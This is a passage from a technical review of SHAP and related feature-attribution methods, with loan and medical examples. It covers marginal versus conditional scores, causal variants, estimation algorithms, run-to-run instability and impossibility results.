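The marginal scores are 0.5 for *x₁* and 0 for *x₂*. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores 0.25, and *x₂* gets half the credit even though it has no effect on the model.

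Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the dummy axiom, which requires a feature that never changes the result to score zero. The axiom applies to the value function, not to the model, and adding *x₂* does change the result of the conditional value function. The axioms therefore protect users less than they seem to, since a user who hears that irrelevant features score zero will assume that this means irrelevant to the model.

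The marginal version gets the intuitive answer by running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur. A second model, *f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = *x₂*, gives the same output as the first for every real input, but its marginal scores are 0 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0. Its conditional scores are again 0.25 and 0.25. Marginal scores can therefore differ between two models that agree on every real input, while conditional scores can't show which of the two columns a model uses.

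A model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so marginal scores may partly describe behaviour that never affects a real applicant. Kumar and colleagues point out that impossible inputs are almost unavoidable when one column is calculated from others. If a lender's file contains debt, income and the ratio of debt to income, then replacing only the ratio produces a file in which the ratio doesn't match the other two values. The training data contained no such files, so the model's predictions for them may mean very little.

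### Intervening on the model or respecting the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish an applicant's characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. An applicant's age and years in the job are related in complicated ways, but the entered numbers directly cause the model's output, and one can change any of them without changing the rest. The effect of an input can therefore be found by setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they normally do. This gives the marginal formula, which requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. On this view, estimating the conditional average, which is meant to make SHAP more accurate, makes it worse.

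Aas and colleagues want *v(S)* to be the best estimate of the model's prediction for someone who knows only the features in *S*. If "best" means having the smallest expected squared error, that estimate is the model's average prediction conditional on those features. For example, if an applicant is known to be 22, the average excludes the possibility of 25 years in the job. They warn that ignoring such dependence between features can make explanations very wrong, even for a linear model.

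Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because each side measures accuracy against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the mean. They found that the marginal scores came closer to this value, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues took the true Shapley values to be the conditional ones, and found that their own method came closer to those.

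Sundararajan and Najmi describe two practical problems with the conditional version. There may be no past cases that match the applicant's known values. If no other applicant shares any of those values, matching on any single feature leaves only the applicant's own file. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and because each feature comes first equally often, they all score the same. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The seven unused features still got conditional scores, and when a tiny amount of random noise made every value unique, all ten scores were identical. Counting similar patients as matches helps, but then the scores depend on how similar they have to be.

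Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. For example, the model 100*x* + *y* might have three equally common inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising *y* from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. But when *x* is 1, the conditional score of *y* is about +16 if *y* is 0 and about −8 if *y* is 1. This happens because *y* is 0 only when *x* is 1, so *y* being 0 implies a high output. A user seeing these scores would probably conclude that raising *y* lowers the output.

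### Credit decisions and gene discovery

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that both versions are legitimate ways to answer different questions. The paper tests this on two cases.

In the credit case, they trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal score and by conditional score, then followed each ranking to set features to their average values one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the definition, because in a logistic regression the marginal score is exactly how far the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The conditional ranking did worse because it also gave scores to features that were merely correlated with the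 ones the model used, and changing those features doesn't affect the prediction.

The other case was about scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ones. A biologist wants every promising gene on the list for further tests, regardless of which ones the Lasso picked.

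However, when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal scores did about as well as the conditional ones. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. They tested only linear models, so it is unclear whether this would work with more complex ones.

If an applicant asks the lender which entries in the file raised the model's score, the marginal version is the right one. If the applicant asks for a comparison with a particular successful applicant, the lender can use that person's file as a fixed baseline. A regulator may want to know whether the score carries information about race, which the model doesn't receive but could infer from the postcode. Marginal attributions can't show this, because they are always zero for a feature the model doesn't use.

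Conditional scores can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. In a survey of about 25,000 Americans, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left body mass index out of the model but included it in the explanation, where it got credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. They suggest the same method could show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, though simpler checks for correlation exist.

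Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional score could wrongly suggest that a model uses a feature the rules forbid. Both sides are right, as long as the auditor says whether the goal is to learn what the model uses or what its output reveals.

### Why the repairs need causal knowledge

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22". The marginal version depends on unrealistic inputs, and the conditional version requires a separate model of how the features are related. The conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes.

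In the loan example from the previous section, with only debt and missed payments in the model, debt scores 0.20 and missed payments score 0.30. Suppose the file lists missed payments in two identical columns. The predictions don't change, but the conditional score of debt rises to 0.23, and each of the identical columns scores 0.13. Together they score 0.27, less than the single column did before. If one column were a protected characteristic and the other a perfect proxy for it, two audits of the same model could report different amounts of discrimination, depending on whether they counted both columns.

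One proposed fix uses knowledge of which features cause others. Frye, Feige and Rowat average only over the orders in which causes are added before their effects. If the second column is a copy of the first, it is always added later, contributes nothing and scores zero. This method deliberately gives up the symmetry axiom, and it works only if the analyst knows which column is the copy. Kumar and colleagues, who discuss the method, consider the scores' heavy dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

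Causal Shapley values use such knowledge to fill in the absent features:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* means that someone sets the features in *S* to their values instead of just observing them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changing a number given to the model, which doesn't change the other inputs. Here the change happens in the world, so it also affects whatever those features cause.

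The two-feature example shows why this requires more than data. If *x₁* causes *x₂*, or if something else causes both, setting *x₂* to 1 does not change *x₁*, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. If *x₂* causes *x₁*, setting *x₂* to 1 makes *x₁* equal to 1 as well, and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25. The data look the same in all three cases, so the causal structure has to come from another source.

Even researchers who accept a causal structure disagree about how to use it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, consider a model with two features, one of which influences the other. Suppose education influences income. The marginal version misses the part of education's effect that works through income. The conditional version gives income some of education's credit, because a high income suggests a good education even though it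 didn't cause it. If education must always be added before income, it gets no credit for the effect the two features have only in combination. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the credit among the arrows of the causal diagram instead of the features, so that education's direct effect and its effect through income count separately. Their method still needs the correct diagram.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how conditional Shapley values can mislead scientists. In their example, doctors test patients for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patients have eaten breakfast. The glucose level is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Carbohydrates have no effect on whether a patient in the example has diabetes, but conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against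 the disease.

The reason is that a high-carbohydrate breakfast can also raise glucose. A reading of 125 is normal for a healthy patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100. With an intake of only 10, the expected reading is 89 for a healthy patient and 129 for a diabetic one, so 125 suggests diabetes. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes.

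Martin and Haufe change the contribution of a feature *j* to

$$E[Y \mid X_j,\, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)]$$

where *Y* is the outcome, here diabetes. The feature being scored remains an observation, but the others count as set from outside. If someone had set the patient's glucose artificially, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and knowing about breakfast would say nothing about the disease. Breakfast therefore scores zero. The method requires a causal diagram and assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables.

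A score of zero is correct for a researcher looking for causes of diabetes, but it would mislead a doctor checking a diagnostic model. A good model has to adjust the glucose reading for breakfast, and the negative score correctly shows that this model does.

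## How the scores are estimated and how much they vary

Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating the value function for every subset of the features. Three features have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and thirty have about a billion. In the marginal version, each subset also takes one prediction per background row, so a single explanation with ten features and 100 rows takes 102,400 predictions. The general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method for all models. SHAP therefore either estimates the scores from a sample of subsets or uses a shortcut that works for one type of model.

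Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sort 24 methods by how they fill in absent features and how they avoid evaluating every subset of features. The first choice defines the scores. The second should affect only speed and accuracy, but some shortcuts also change which scores are being estimated.

### Sampling orders of features

The simplest estimator follows the definition, but averages each feature's contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.

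In the earlier example with debt (D), missed payments (M) and years in the job (Y), the exact scores are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05. If the software drew only the orders D, M, Y and D, Y, M, it would report 0.10, 0.45 and 0.05. These estimates still add up to 0.60 because the changes along any single order add up to 0.60. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders drawn. For debt, it is about 0.01 after 100 orders and half that after 400.

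Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. The orders D, M, Y and Y, M, D together give the exact scores, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05. Each feature in any pair comes after the other once, so each gets half of their joint effect. The estimate is therefore exact whenever no joint effect involves more than two features.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing also helps in more complicated models. It shows that Shapley values depend only on the difference between the value of each subset and the value of its complement, the set of all the other features. Anything the two values have in common doesn't affect the scores, and always sampling a subset together with its complement cancels this common part so that it doesn't add noise.

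### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. The software draws a sample of subsets and computes the value function for each. It then fits the additive model *g* from the Shapley section to the results, with this weight on a subset *S* of the *n* features:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The term in large brackets is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times smaller. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite, so the fitted model has to match the original model's output exactly for both sets, and the scores sum to the difference between those two outputs.

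In the loan example, the other six subsets all have the same weight, and the regression returns 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05. It fits those six subsets poorly. For example, it predicts a risk of 0.30 when only debt is present, while the value function gives 0.20. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights to make the coefficients equal the Shapley values, rather than to predict the model's output well.

Each sampled subset helps to estimate every feature's score, so Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer predictions than sampling feature orders does. With few features, it can use every subset and return exact values. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several estimators on models whose true scores they could calculate. Kernel SHAP with paired subsets was the most efficient on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, it was less efficient than methods that estimate each feature separately and take more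 samples for the features whose contributions vary most. Many of the 280 features probably had almost no effect, so these methods used few samples on them.

Later estimators fit more complex models than a linear one. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds joint effects of features to the regression and still recovers the Shapley values when the sample covers all subsets. Fumagalli and colleagues keep only the terms that can affect the scores. On a health survey with 79 features and a budget of 5,864 subsets, their method had a mean squared error of 0.00006, compared with 0.0006 for a refined version of Kernel SHAP and 0.0035 for sampling feature orders.

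Some estimators instead train a second model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the value function, and then compute that model's exact Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that without a correction these estimates may never reach the true scores, even with unlimited samples, because the second model may be unable to reproduce the value function.

### Shortcuts for trees and neural networks

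Tree SHAP can compute exact scores for decision trees without going through the subsets of features. For example, a leaf might hold a risk of 0.8 for people with heavy debt and at least two missed payments. If an applicant meets both conditions and a background row meets neither, only subsets that contain both features lead to this leaf, so each feature gets 0.4 from it. Tree SHAP does this for every leaf, adds up the results and averages them over the background rows. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the scores of all the trees in an ensemble.

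Tree SHAP's running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background rows. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimate that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease model, which used 333 features and data from 10,745 patient visits. Tree SHAP's scores also have no sampling error.

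The original version of Tree SHAP, which only approximates the conditional scores, needs no background rows. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that took it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows how to do this for all feature subsets at once by tracking the share of subsets of each size that reaches each leaf. The method returns the same numbers every time, so rerunning it can't reveal the approximation error.

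Neural networks have no equally good shortcut. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them by working backwards from the output, as if the network were linear. This is fast but inexact, and extra computing time doesn't remove the error.

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute exact values for some networks with tools developed to prove that a network behaves safely. They group the subsets of features, calculate the smallest and largest contribution a feature could make within each group, and split the groups until the two limits are close enough. The user can stop early and still have a guaranteed range for each score. The method can handle far more subsets than checking them one by one, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

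Another option is to train a second network to produce the scores. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains this network on many inputs, using the same kind of weighted regression error that Kernel SHAP minimises for one input. The trained network returns all the scores for a new input in a single pass, orders of magnitude faster than sampling. The accuracy of the scores depends on how well the training went, and a second training run would give somewhat different scores.

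| Estimator | Target | Same scores on every run? | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | The chosen value function | No | Error shrinks towards zero |
| Kernel SHAP | The chosen value function | Only if it uses all subsets | Error shrinks towards zero |
| Tree SHAP with background rows | Marginal scores | Yes | Already exact for those rows |
| Original Tree SHAP | Rough version of the conditional scores | Yes | Error remains |
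| Deep SHAP | Rough version of the marginal scores | Yes | Error remains |
| FastSHAP | Conditional scores | Yes, until someone retrains it | Better training helps, without a guarantee |

The table assumes that the background rows stay the same. Analysts often draw these rows as a small random sample of the training data, and a new sample changes the scores even when the rest of the calculation is exact.

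### Running the same explanation again

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary with the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. They used four tabular datasets (two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes) and drew 100 background rows at a time, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials. In one test, they kept the trained model and reran the explainer with five seeds. In another, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's setting fixed.

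When they reran only the explainer, the top-ranked feature often changed. These are the results for Kernel SHAP and a neural network called FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | People tested | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

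The set of the top three features differed in 28% of pairs of runs on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on the income data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. If a lender rejected an applicant in Give Me Some Credit and listed the top three features as reasons, another run would have about an even chance of changing at least one of them.

For one German Credit applicant, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, the three highest-ranked features varied widely across five runs. One run ranked loan amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, current account status and credit history highest. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

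Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) and uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but those for confident predictions could also change as much as rankings that the researchers had shuffled at random for comparison. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, possibly because all the scores were small and close together, so slight changes were enough to reorder them.

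For the same reason, the usual measure of stability, the distance between two lists of scores, can be small even when the top feature changes. If one run gives income 0.050 and debt 0.048, and the next run swaps them, the distance is only about 0.003. Hwang and colleagues counted a distance as large if it exceeded what randomly assigned scores would produce, about 0.12 for ten features by their formula. Almost no pair of runs exceeded that threshold. The swap is harmless to an analyst who reads both scores, but an applicant who receives only the top reason would be given a different one.

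Hwang and colleagues caution that they can't attribute all the variation to the background rows, because on German Credit some of it may come from which feature subsets Kernel SHAP sampled. That dataset has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets. Kernel SHAP sampled 1,024 of them, and the study's seed setting did not control which ones. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so Kernel SHAP covered every subset.

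### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can also rank the features differently for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they often encountered disagreements between them. The interviewees cared about whether methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. Almost all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

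Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news articles and one set of images. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position among their top 11 words less than 10% of the time.

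On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.90 when both methods scored the same large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. Sarpong and Commey summarize the study with a median correlation below 0.5, but a single figure can't represent results that vary this widely.

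Sampling error is not the main cause of disagreement between attribution methods. On COMPAS, Kernel SHAP used all 128 subsets of features, so its Shapley values were exact. For the other sampling methods, Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably or used far more samples than usual. They suggest that more complex models may be harder to explain, which leads different methods to produce different errors.

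Much of the disagreement, however, can arise even when every method is correct. In the earlier linear loan model, where each missed payment adds 4 points of risk, an applicant with no missed payments has a plain gradient of +4, a gradient times input of 0 and a Shapley value of −2. The gradient measures how steeply the risk would rise with missed payments, gradient times input measures how much the applicant's missed payments add compared with having none, and the Shapley value measures how their contribution compares with the average. As these differences would suggest, Krishna and colleagues found that on the tabular data the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each pair disagreed strongly with the other.

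Practitioners rarely resolve disagreements this way. In a second survey, Krishna and colleagues asked the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work how they dealt with them. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and about a third had no clear answer.

### What more computation can remove

More computation reduces sampling error. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, the share of run pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit. On Diabetes, the share fell to zero when Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with all the training rows, because Kernel SHAP still sampled the feature subsets. Even with 100 background rows, a single run explaining the 9,000 people in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

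More computation makes the marginal and conditional scores more precise, but they still approach different values. Similarly, replacing the training data with 100 cluster centres, a common way to save time, can give stable scores that differ from the full-data scores. On Give Me Some Credit, repeated runs with cluster centres agreed closely. But for a decision tree, the top three features differed from those for the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for 100 randomly chosen rows. An analyst who compared the two options by stability alone would choose the cluster centres, even though their scores are further from the full-data scores.

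Two training runs can produce equally accurate models that use the features differently, so even exact scores should differ between them. Hwang and colleagues found that, on the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, while on the two large ones rerunning the explainer had the greater effect. A lender explaining one decision can ignore the variation between models, because only one model made the decision. To learn which features predict default in general, the lender has to compare scores across several trained models.

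## Why a score does not say what happens when a feature changes

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of getting a loan from a single feature, the balance on the applicant's credit cards. The estimate is 0.2 for a balance of $0, perhaps because many people without a balance have no credit history. It is 0.7 for $5,000 and 0.5 for $6,000. An applicant owes $5,000, and the baseline is $0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5. Owing another $1,000 would lower the estimate to 0.5, although the applicant might take the positive score to mean that a higher balance would help.

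The score is correct. Any complete method would return +0.5, and more computation wouldn't change it. The score compares a balance of $5,000 with a balance of $0, so the model's output at $6,000 has no effect on it.

### Two common inferences

People often use attribution scores to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. In recourse, for example, they look for a change that would turn a rejection into an approval. They take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a negative score to mean that raising the feature would lower it.

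The other use is checking whether the model ignores a feature, for example when an auditor looks for spurious features. People take a score near zero to mean that the output doesn't depend on the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the patient eligibility rules and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

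Both inferences are about how the model would behave if the input were slightly different. Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) prove that, without further assumptions, scores from SHAP or Integrated Gradients are no better than random guessing for making either inference.

### The impossibility theorem

The first of the theorem's three premises is that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP meet both conditions. LIME and the plain gradient don't, and completeness can also fail on language models, so the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

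The second premise is that the class of models the user's model might belong to includes some that behave near the input in whatever way the user is asking about and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can meet this condition if they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

The third premise is that the baseline includes a value outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single row with a value somewhat outside the neighbourhood is enough to meet this premise. An all-black image or a row of zeros usually meets it too.

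The credit-card example shows how these premises work together. Suppose the user wants to know how the output changes between $4,000 and $6,000. Here are four possible models, each of which follows straight lines between the listed values:

| Model | $0 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | Score at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
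| Flat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Rising, with a high output at $0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Three models that behave differently around $5,000 have the same score, and two models that behave identically there have opposite scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test. The user has a null hypothesis, such as "raising the balance raises the output", and an alternative, such as "raising the balance lowers it". A test is any rule that turns the scores into a decision to keep or reject the null hypothesis, and it may involve chance. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken from the model on which the rule does worst. According to the theorem, every such rule satisfies

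$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which already reaches this limit.

To see why no rule can do better, suppose a rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability *p* when the score is +0.3. It is then right about the rising model with probability 1 − *p* and about the falling model with probability *p*. Specificity is at most 1 − *p* and sensitivity at most *p*, so they can't add up to more than 1.

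The full proof constructs such a pair for any input, any two local behaviours and any number of features. It uses models that add up one function per feature. Linearity makes a feature's score depend only on its own function, and completeness makes the score equal that function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. The function follows a straight line outside the neighbourhood of the input, and tilting this line changes the average without changing the function near the input. The right tilt can therefore give the score any value, whatever the local behaviour.

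A score only summarizes a model, so different models can have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that one can always find two models that share a score but differ in exactly the respect the user is testing.

Completeness and linearity are compatible, and SHAP has both, so the theorem is also not a proof that desirable properties conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), by contrast, proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have three desirable properties at once, including faithfulness and stability.

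For the flat model in the table, however, completeness conflicts with a rule an auditor might want, that a feature scores zero whenever the model ignores it near the input. The model's output at $5,000 is 0.3 higher than at the baseline, and completeness requires the scores to add up to that difference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that no complete method can give zero to every feature that the model ignores locally.

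Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP for future work. They expect a similar result but say it would need a different proof. The conditional version does not avoid the problem in the credit-card example, because with a single feature the conditional and marginal versions are the same.

In a small enough neighbourhood of the input, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods such as SHAP do no better than guessing. But the gradient contains no information about what happens further away. Paying off $3,000, for example, may move an applicant to a part of the curve where the slope is different.

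### How often the inferences fail

The theorem describes a worst case, which may not be typical. A learning algorithm fitted the lender's model to real data, and nobody designed the model to mislead people who read its attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule out better results in practice, and they examine average performance in two ways.

The first uses simple models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *n* is fixed and *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1. The baseline values average zero, and their *n*th powers average between 0.5 and 1. The score and the slope then have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time.

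For example, suppose *n* = 2 and the baseline is split equally between −0.8 and 0.8. If *a* is 1, the model's output is 0 at the input and averages 0.64 over the baseline, so the score is −0.64. But the slope at the input is +1, so raising *x* raises the output. With this baseline, the score and the slope have opposite signs for every *a* between 0.5 and about 2.8, which covers 31% of the random draws. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the error rate in this family stays below one half. The sign is therefore right more often than wrong, but it is still a poor basis for advice to applicants.

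The second approach was an experiment with eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data about wine, credit approval, chess endgames, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were collections of images of handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects and animals. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test examples.

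They found the right answers by running the networks. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the example in which only that feature varied, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For the recourse test, they checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up or when it went down. For the test for ignored features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of features in a comparison sample. They then tried to predict these answers from the scores, using the signed score for recourse and its size for ignored features, with 40 cut-offs.

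SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Results were similar whether the feature varied by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of its range. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero. On the tables, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing, but they failed in many other cases. On the images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tables may have been simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide.

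These results are strong evidence against reading scores in the usual way, but the study design limits how far they generalize. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled ten pixels at a time. People usually look at regions of an attribution map, and a score for a whole region might predict more.

The recourse test also used the score without considering whether the feature was above or below its average. This matters even for a linear model, where the SHAP score is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so the score has the opposite sign from the weight when the value is below average. If half of the applicants are below average, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for that half, and a test based on the sign would do no better than guessing even though SHAP describes the model perfectly.

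The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere. If a user knows the model is linear, they can get a feature's exact weight by dividing its score by the difference between its value and its average. If the feature is at its average, the score is zero and the user needs a second applicant whose value differs from the average. For other models, this division gives only the average effect per unit between the baseline and the input. In the opening example, that is +0.1 for every $1,000, which has the wrong sign at $5,000.

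Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven had already proved that attribution methods whose scores change smoothly with the input can fail to provide recourse near a decision boundary, where the helpful direction of change switches. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss this result, which isn't limited to complete methods. Their own theorem is broader in that it applies to every input, but it covers only complete and linear methods.

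### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues raise a separate objection based on logic. They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They compare this classification with exact Shapley values, so estimation error does not affect the comparison.

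Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give a counterexample with only two features. In lending terms, suppose a model rates applicants according to whether they have a guarantor, who promises to pay if they don't, and whether they own a home:

| Guarantor | Homeowner | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

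An applicant who has a guarantor and owns a home gets a rating of 1. Having a guarantor is enough for this rating. Home ownership is irrelevant because selling the home would not change the rating.

The scores here assume that all four combinations are equally common. The average rating is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only the guarantor is known, 1.25 when only home ownership is known, and 1 when both are known. The guarantor adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, because it then lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These average to a score of zero. Home ownership adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores +0.25. Home ownership therefore gets all the credit, although changing it would not change this applicant's rating, which is fixed by the guarantor.

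The fault can also occur when the scores are computed from a fixed baseline instead of an average over the data. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, the relevant feature again scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1. It can also occur without yes-or-no features or sudden jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model with two numerical features in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.5.

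*Explainability is NOT a Game* shows how cases far from the input can affect the ranking. Two decision trees predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Both predict one activity for every honours student. Among the other students, both predict none for those in science or the humanities. They differ only for arts students who aren't honours students. One tree predicts seven activities for those from urban homes and four for the rest, and the other predicts three and two. For an urban honours student in science, the scores are:

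| Feature | Tree that predicts 7 and 4 | Tree that predicts 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0.00 | +0.28 |
| Urban home | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

For this student, both trees behave the same way, and only her honours status affects the prediction. Yet honours status ranks last for one tree and first for the other, because the trees make different predictions for students unlike her. As in the credit-card table, the score depends on how the model behaves far from the case being explained.

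Such examples could be rare. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents counts for all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% |
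| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% |

A function is counted if the problem appears on even one of its 16 possible inputs. Counting inputs instead gives lower rates. Across the 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10% and ranks first in about 0.16%. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that a learning algorithm would be unlikely to produce, so the counts don't give an error rate for trained models.

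A deeper reply is that a feature can be relevant in other senses. Home ownership makes a large difference to the model's output for applicants without a guarantor, and the Shapley value compares the applicant with an average that includes those people. If one doesn't yet know about the guarantor, learning that someone owns a home improves the output one would expect from the model.

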